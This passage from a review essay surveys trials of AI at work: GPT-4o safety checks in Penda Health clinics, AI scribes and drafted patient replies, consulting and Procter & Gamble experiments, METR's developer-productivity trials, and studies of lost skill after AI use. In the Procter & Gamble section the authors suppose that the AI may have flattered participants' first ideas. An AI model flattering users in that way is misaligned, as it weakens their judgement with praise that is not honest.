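A warning light reduces how much a checker has to search, which addresses Feigh's point that people do not know where an error might be. But planted errors may be easier for other models to spot than ChatGPT's natural mistakes. If all three rating models shared one of those natural mistakes, as Gemini and Sonnet often did in Shi and colleagues' experiment, the physician would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

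### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

The trials by Goh and colleagues and the planted-error trials involved no patients. Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, tested a language model during real consultations. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and often work without a senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check notes as the officer types them, but the officer makes every decision. A green light means the tool found no problem, a yellow one is an optional warning, and a red one opens an alert that the officer has to acknowledge.

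This arrangement reverses the usual roles: the person does the work and the AI checks it. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant who otherwise "would have just gone home." She heard the telltale sound through her own stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. One fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14 would be a large improvement in ordinary care.

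The tool also made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 minutes without it. At about 3.4 extra minutes per visit, clinicians spent roughly 48 minutes for each treatment error they avoided, although the same minutes also helped them avoid other errors. The extra time rose with the number of times the tool ran during a visit, which suggests that clinicians spent that time responding to the feedback. The clinicians responsible for the patients did this extra work themselves.

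Korom and colleagues also found signs that clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits in which at least one part of the record was rated red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Clinicians were apparently avoiding some mistakes before the tool could flag them. They may also have learned to write notes that avoided red ratings, since the tool could check only what they typed.

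The reviewing physicians had the same limitation. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Two physicians who reviewed the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients reported not feeling better after treatment, similar to the 4.3% in the other group. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

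A later randomised trial, led by researchers outside both companies, measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

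Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, possibly because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

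The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement, so it rules out a large benefit within two weeks but not a smaller one. Many primary-care patients get better whatever the clinician does, so even better decisions may change few short-term outcomes.

The records improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, AI raised the odds of a higher rating from an expert panel by 74% for the diagnosis and 71% for the treatment plan. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, with a slight tendency towards longer visits in the AI group. The earlier study found much more extra time. Penda had encouraged clinicians to use the tool during that study, whereas the trial offered no additional incentives, so the officers may have spent less time on its advice.

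### Good alerts that clinicians did not follow

Agweyu and colleagues' panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' responses justified in only 28.4% of cases.

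If the panel was right, the officers' main problem was that they left a lot of good advice unused, which is the opposite of automation bias. They retained full responsibility for their patients, but this did not lead them to act on every sound warning.

Some of their refusals may have been more sensible than they appeared. One clinician in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Others wanted the tool to take more account of Kenyan guidelines and locally available drugs. An officer with the patient may also know that the patient cannot afford a test or will not come back for the result.

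Ignoring a correct alert can seriously harm a patient. In the early weeks of Korom and colleagues' study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not yet appear reliably. In the group without AI, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had raised alerts in the background that the clinician could not see. These cases suggest that the tool might prevent some deaths, but they also show how it can expose clinicians to more blame, because an alert leaves a record that could matter in a malpractice claim.

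### Notes and replies to patients

AI scribes help with paperwork, describing medical decisions that the clinician has already made. A scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician corrects and signs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to neither. Relative to physicians without a scribe, those assigned one product reduced their time on each note by about 10%, and those assigned the other showed no clear change. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger.

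A small Japanese trial, which Agweyu and colleagues cite, compared notes that clinicians wrote alone with notes they wrote with a language model. The model improved the quality of the notes without making the work less accurate or less efficient. A clinician who has just seen the patient can easily check such a note from memory, but a colleague who reads it months later cannot.

When AI drafts replies to patients' messages, any measure of time saved has to include the time physicians spend reading. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied physicians in San Diego whose software offered a draft answer to each message. With the drafts, physicians spent about 22% more time reading, and their replies were about 18% longer, which gave patients more to read. The time they spent replying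 did not fall significantly. The physicians were not randomly assigned, so other differences could have contributed, but the result fits a shift from writing to checking.

Physicians do not always check AI-drafted replies to patients well. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary-care physicians to answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Only one physician addressed all four errors, and the physicians sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. In a workplace record, an unedited reply appears as the largest time saving, even when it contains a mistake.

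### Judgement, accuracy or a missing step

In these trials, the savings in work and the improvements in decisions had different causes. The one large saving, in MASAI, came from letting one radiologist decide where two had decided before. AI made this possible by finding the scans most likely to show cancer, but the hospital still had to choose to drop the second reading, a choice that an individual doctor with a chatbot usually cannot make.

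Decisions often improved because the AI itself was accurate. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone, so there is no sign that their judgement improved on its score. In colonoscopy and mammography, AI found things that doctors might have overlooked, and the doctors decided which of them mattered. Human judgement contributed most in MASAI, where radiologists dismissed hundreds of false alarms, and in the Penda clinics, where officers seem to have learned to avoid some errors. But physicians in the diagnosis trial failed to benefit from much of GPT-4's accuracy, and clinical officers ignored many correct alerts.

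In a Spanish study of 11,998 women, which Hernström and colleagues discuss, a screening programme added AI and kept both readers. Radiologists found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 5.7 among similar women from earlier years. The share of women recalled rose from 6.2% to 6.6%, and the number of readings did not fall.

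## Randomised trials in offices and software development

Much of the case that AI amplifies people's abilities rests on trials of office work. Participants wrote and planned faster with AI, and graders preferred the work done with AI without knowing which work that was. In most of these trials, nobody had to answer for the work afterwards. Experienced programmers who did have to answer for their work took longer with AI in early 2025, although newer tools have probably ended that slowdown.

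### Writing and product ideas

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, economists at MIT, ran one of the first trials of ChatGPT at work. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), they gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs and let half use ChatGPT. That half finished about 40% sooner, and experienced people from the same occupations rated their texts 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most. Noy and Zhang did not count the graders' time, and no employer or client had to rely on the texts. The version of ChatGPT they tested is long out of date, but later trials have used much the same design.

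One of these trials took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in 2024. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues asked 791 employees to spend a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as an idea for a new product or package. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Experts scored the quality of the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

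Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, people alone with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. This is about as close as any trial has come to supporting the bicycle analogy. AI also helped people work outside their own field. Researchers without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared among people using AI.

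The proposals also became much longer. People working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and 890 with it. At 240 words a minute, a manager would need almost four minutes to read the longer version instead of about a minute and a half. A better idea is worth the extra reading time, but the manager has to spend that time, and the quality scores don't account for it.

AI helped people less with choosing between ideas. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked the idea experts rated highest about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. The ideas picked with AI were still better on average, because AI had improved all five. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have flattered people's first ideas, or that people may have understood ideas less well when they had not worked them out themselves.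 Either effect would weaken opportunity judgement.

### Faster, more persuasive and more often wrong

An earlier trial at Boston Consulting Group included a task on which the AI was likely to fail. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training package on how to use it. The trial used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023.

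About half the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe in 18 small tasks, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these tasks well. The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from staff interviews held details that changed the answer. GPT-4 usually missed these details unless someone guided it.

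| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe launch: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand choice: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand choice: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand choice: coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe launch, AI improved speed, quality and the amount of work done. On the brand choice, it saved time but made consultants more likely to give the wrong answer. Dividing the average time by the share of correct answers gives about 44 minutes in all three groups, so AI saved no time per correct answer. Wrong recommendations per 100 rose from 16 without AI to 29 with it, and to 40 with both AI and training. The training may have made consultants trust the tool more, though the difference between the two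 AI groups could be due to chance.

The wrong answers also became harder to recognise. Graders who did not know the solution scored each recommendation for clarity and persuasiveness. Wrong answers scored 5.3 without AI and roughly 7 with it, while correct answers without AI scored 6.0. A partner at the firm who judged the work by how well it read would therefore have preferred a wrong answer written with AI to a right one written without it. This result fits Fahn and Li's warning that polish is no longer evidence of care.

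The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the trial cannot show how often consultants meet such tasks. A 2026 model might well solve this one. The task looked only as hard as those GPT-4 could do, which is a problem for the person who signs the recommendation. The consultants had a bonus and their reputation with supervisors at stake, but no client acted on their advice. The graders had no time limit, and the results do not include the time they spent.

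### Developers who felt faster and were slower

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with programmers who had to maintain the code they produced. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who helped maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, describes the trial as the first independent randomised one among the studies it covers.

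The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F,

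where T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The forecast adjusts for difficulty, because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Without the adjustment, the difference would have been 34%.

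The developers had expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

People do not always overrate AI's help. At Procter & Gamble, people who used AI produced better proposals than those working alone without it, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top 10%. In both trials, though, people misjudged AI's effect on their work.

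### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to label what the developers were doing about every ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting, or about 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task. Checking therefore added work but does not explain the whole slowdown, especially since AI also saved some coding. Failed attempts wasted time too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and starting again by hand.

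Maintainers of old projects answer for their code. Another developer normally reviews each change before it is added, and the maintainer may have to repair it years later. All of the developers said they submitted only high-quality changes. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. They also knew things that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking lines had to stay so that older programs would still work. The AI did not have this information, so the developers had to catch the resulting mistakes.

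But these developers were unusually fast without help, so the trial cannot separate the effect of their responsibility from the effect of their expertise. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best and seemed more useful on unfamiliar ones. A newcomer might have saved time with the same tool, even while reading every line. The maintainers' accountability was also professional and social, since a bad change could harm their reputation but would rarely lead to a lawsuit.

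Working with AI may have taken less mental effort even though it took more time. Some developers said it was less effort, while others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Lower effort might help explain why they felt faster.

### The slowdown no longer holds

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through programming tasks largely on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase), and by 4% for the 47 new developers (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

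Neither result rules out zero effect, but both rule out a slowdown as large as 19%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, and 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

The true gain was probably larger than the trial measured. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has five tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, four take 96 minutes and one takes 10. If the developer holds back the last one, the trial would measure a saving of 4%, although AI would save 21% across all five.

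For these reasons, METR (2026) calls its estimate an unreliable signal and probably a lower bound. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have put some developers off. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. Even with these problems in the second trial, the 19% slowdown is not a good description of current tools, which are newer still than the ones tested there, but it remains good evidence that skilled people can misjudge a tool they use every day.

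### Easy tests and responsible producers

Before METR's trial, several experiments had found that AI made programmers much faster. Becker and colleagues discuss one by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. The programmers could see the automatic tests that the server had to pass, so they knew at once whether it worked, and nobody had to maintain it afterwards.

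| Work | Was the output easy to test? | Did the producer have to stand behind it? | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short professional texts | Quick to read, but no test | No | 40% less time, higher ratings |
| Shoe launch | No single right answer | Bonus at stake, but no client | 23% to 28% less time, higher ratings |
| Brand choice | Only by studying the interviews | Bonus at stake, but no client | 18% to 30% less time, more wrong answers |
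| Ideas at Procter & Gamble | No, short of developing the product | Managers saw the best ideas | Higher ratings |
| Simple web server | Yes, automatically | No | 56% faster |
| Mature software, early 2025 | Partly | Yes | 19% more time |
| Open-source software, late 2025 | Partly | Yes | 4% to 18% less time, but uncertain |

The largest gain came when a machine could check the result and the programmer had no further responsibility for it. Only people responsible for code that tests could partly check were slowed down. Tests can show whether a program runs, but a maintainer also has to consider documentation, style and whether the next person will understand the code. This pattern supports the view that AI tools shift work onto the people who answer for decisions, although the trials also differed in their tasks, participants and AI quality.

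The second METR trial counts against a strong version of that view. Its developers still worked on their own projects but no longer seemed to lose time. A tool that makes fewer mistakes need not slow down the people responsible for the result. The developers may also have saved time by checking less, and some told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. But *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced professionals generally keep control of coding agents instead of trusting output they haven't read.

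None of these trials involved someone like a lawyer or an auditor, whose work is hard to test and who could lose a licence over a serious mistake. Office trials therefore provide little evidence about the people most relevant to the rival view, that AI tools shift work onto those who answer for decisions.

### The colleague's time

METR measured more of the work than most trials do because it included the time developers spent making corrections after a colleague's review. These corrections took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. METR did not measure the time the colleague spent reviewing. In the earlier example of one document, a trial that timed only the producer would not have counted the reviewer's extra work.

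Longer reviews can also offset the time a developer saves by using AI. According to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, developers in the first trial added roughly 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Suppose a change takes a developer 100 minutes and a colleague 20 minutes to review, and AI cuts the developer's time by 18 minutes. If review time rises in proportion to length, the review takes 37 minutes, and the two people together save little more than a minute. They save almost 14 minutes at the low end of the range and lose 13 at the high end.

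Review time might rise more slowly than the length of the code, because reviewers may skim repetitive parts. It could also rise faster if the author no longer understands the code well enough to explain it. Using observational data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that review times rose after firms adopted coding agents.

### Work that nobody would have done before

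Trials of short, fixed tasks can also underestimate the benefits of AI. Becker and colleagues had developers choose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so they couldn't make AI look good by splitting one job into several. But a list drawn up in advance leaves out most of the work that people take on only because it takes little effort with AI.

Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart of her data in 1 hour. Building it by hand would have taken 20 hours, and the chart is worth only 3 hours of her time to her, so she would never have built it without AI. Her real gain is 2 hours, which is the chart's value minus the hour she spent. A trial with a fixed list of tasks would record no gain, while asking her how much faster AI made the work would suggest that she saved 19 hours.

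METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked about value. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between felt and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

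Kwa starts from output instead of opinions. Staff at Anthropic added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half of their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the increase in their total output at

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The rest of researchers' work limits their output, so eight times as much code yields less than three times as much research. If AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, and AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree. The model assumes that researchers spend their time where it is most useful, and Kwa admits that people may write extra code because it is fun.

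Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a more recent trial, in which its researchers gave 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted a coding agent two months of access to Claude Code. Over six months, those with access started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they did not submit or post more papers. They were also more likely to use AI to test whether their results held up under different assumptions (39% against 28%), a check that researchers might otherwise skip.

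Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to publications. The averages also include people who hardly used the tool. Among those with access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. But researchers must answer for every result in a paper they submit, while starting a project commits them to very little. If the extra projects never become papers, AI will have made it easier to start research but not to produce work that researchers are willing to put their names to.

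## Tests of unaided skill after work with AI

To find out whether AI leaves people's own abilities intact, researchers let people work with a tool, then take it away and test what they can do alone. They compare the results with those of people who never had the tool, or with the same people's earlier results. Equal scores suggest that the tool left ability unchanged. Lower scores suggest that the tool did work that would have helped people learn or stay in practice, and higher scores suggest that people learned something from using it.

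The result matters for accountability because people who cannot do a task will often struggle to notice when AI has done it badly. Records of AI use at work cannot settle how AI affects skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records mostly show people using skills they already have, while the experiments that measure learning are much smaller.

### School mathematics

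*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems, then took a closed-book exam with similar problems. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others could also use either an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 or a version with safeguards. The version with safeguards had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

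| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 percentage points (interval about 1 to 10). The version with safeguards largely avoided this loss. Students who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as those with a textbook, but no higher in the exam.

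In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from students letting the ordinary chatbot do the work. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and its reply was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes did not explain most of the harm, because students did not do clearly worse on exam problems when its reasoning on the matching practice problem was often faulty. The students did not think they had learned less, so they had no reason to practise more.

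Students took the exam at the end of the same session, so the experiment does not show how much they remembered weeks later. It also cannot separate the effect of withholding answers from that of giving the chatbot the correct solutions.

### Adults and fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that adults also did worse alone after 10 to 15 minutes with AI. Participants worked on fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone tried three more alone. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the practice stage, which weak participants could pass by copying the AI. A second experiment removed this flaw by testing people before giving them AI. Among the 585 people analysed, the gap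 was smaller, at 71% compared with 77%.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Asking for answers may not have caused the difference, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who had access to the AI but did not use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group without access, so they were probably better or more motivated to begin with. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports the same pattern with logic puzzles. It also reports that people asked for help more often when it cost them less.

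Some of the loss may have been of patience rather than ability. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, and those using AI lost access to it without warning. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% among participants who had not used AI.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The 52 participants could already program, but none had used Trio, the library (a collection of ready-made code) needed for the experiment's two tasks. They had up to 35 minutes for both tasks, and half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

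The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The published figures imply an interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more. The AI group saved little time, taking about 23 minutes compared with 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

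Screen recordings suggest that quiz scores depended on how people used AI. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups by how they worked. Average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39% in the three groups that left most of the writing or repairing of code to the assistant, and from 65% to 86% in the three that asked for explanations or asked only about concepts. These figures are only tentative evidence, because each group had just two to seven people and participants chose how to use the assistant.

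Participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as they could for a flat fee, which gave them little reason to stop and learn. Busy workplaces may create the same pressure. The assistant was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, which require even less involvement from the programmer.

### Colonoscopy in Poland, Norway and Japan

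Experienced professionals may instead lose skills they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all performed without the software. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5).

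Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used similar software. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the rates in the two countries are not directly comparable.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after it arrived |
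|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish study is weak evidence that AI caused the decline, because it did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Their caseload rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, which chance alone would tend to produce.

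Even with the software on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the software arrived, although the difference could be chance. Lost skill could explain the drop only if it outweighed the software's benefit, so a change in patients or workload seems at least as likely. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

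If the Polish decline is real, the trials in which AI raised detection may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in such trials may do worse than usual without the software because they have got used to it.

In Norway, neither group's unaided detection changed significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. This does not prove that the doctors kept their skills, because they all went through the three periods in the same order, so added experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped.

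A Japanese study counts against that explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had the software in half of its rooms. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Together, the three studies do not establish that AI erodes experienced doctors' skills.

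### AI that teaches

Some people do better alone after AI has helped them learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people studied mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors was not statistically significant.

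gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* reports a randomised trial in which the AI personalised the problems students worked on. A gain of 0.15 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey lowered scores by about 0.19 standard deviations, so a tool's design may determine whether students gain or lose. Clinicians in Korom and colleagues' Kenyan study also seemed to learn from an AI that checked their work after they had done it.

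Students may not learn more from a better model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used older and newer versions of ChatGPT. Withholding answers is not always best, either. Fourie notes in *Writing Is Not Thinking* that true beginners often learn more from worked examples than from struggling without guidance, while people with some preparation may benefit from trying first.

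### Whether an unused skill matters

A skill that people no longer need may not be worth keeping. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus warns that writing will weaken people's memory. Fourie grants that people had less reason to train their memories once they could write things down, but adds that writing let them build arguments too long to hold in their heads. By the same reasoning, a programmer who forgets the exact commands of a library has lost little if an AI can always supply them. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because people can easily fix such mistakes with AI or a web search.

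This reply is less convincing when the tool can be wrong. Suppose an AI makes 5 errors in 100 cases. A checker who is in practice catches 3 and misses 2, while one who is out of practice catches 1 and misses 4, so the lost skill lets 2 more errors through. If the AI improves to 1 error in 100 cases and the checkers catch the same shares as before, that difference falls to an average of 0.4 errors per 100 cases. Lost skill therefore matters less on average as AI improves. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and a checker who rarely meets one gets little practice at finding them.

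The tool may also be unavailable. Suppose a doctor finds growths in 28% of patients before using AI. After coming to rely on it, the doctor finds them in 34% of patients with AI and 22% without it. The doctor still finds more growths overall than before if the AI is working for more than half of the patients, but patients examined when it is down are worse off than they would have been before the doctor used AI. Bastani and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

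Someone who signs off on a decision needs the skill to make it unaided even when the tool is working, because they may have to overrule the tool and explain why. A doctor who can no longer read a scan has no independent grounds for rejecting the AI's reading, or for defending it after a complaint. The doctor still has formal authority, but is in Woods's double bind. People who answer for decisions therefore have more reason to protect the skills they use to find errors and weigh evidence than the skills that only help them produce a draft.

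### Training the next reviewers

There is little direct evidence on how people learn to review work that they no longer do as juniors. One encouraging study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts during training had taught them to look carefully.

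The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. In Japan, doctors who had started with low detection rates did not clearly improve without AI, even after years of using it. More importantly, the trainees with AI still performed at least 500 colonoscopies themselves under supervision. A junior lawyer whose firm has AI write the first drafts does not get that practice, and is more like the programmers who let the assistant write their code.

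Tests without AI could at least show who is ready to review AI work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Most programmers with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those linked to elite contests that ban AI. The contests may select people who use AI to learn instead of to avoid practice. These are correlations, and the contests identify skilled people but don't necessarily make anyone more skilled. An employer could use a similar test before letting a junior sign off AI work, but juniors who failed would still need somewhere to practise.

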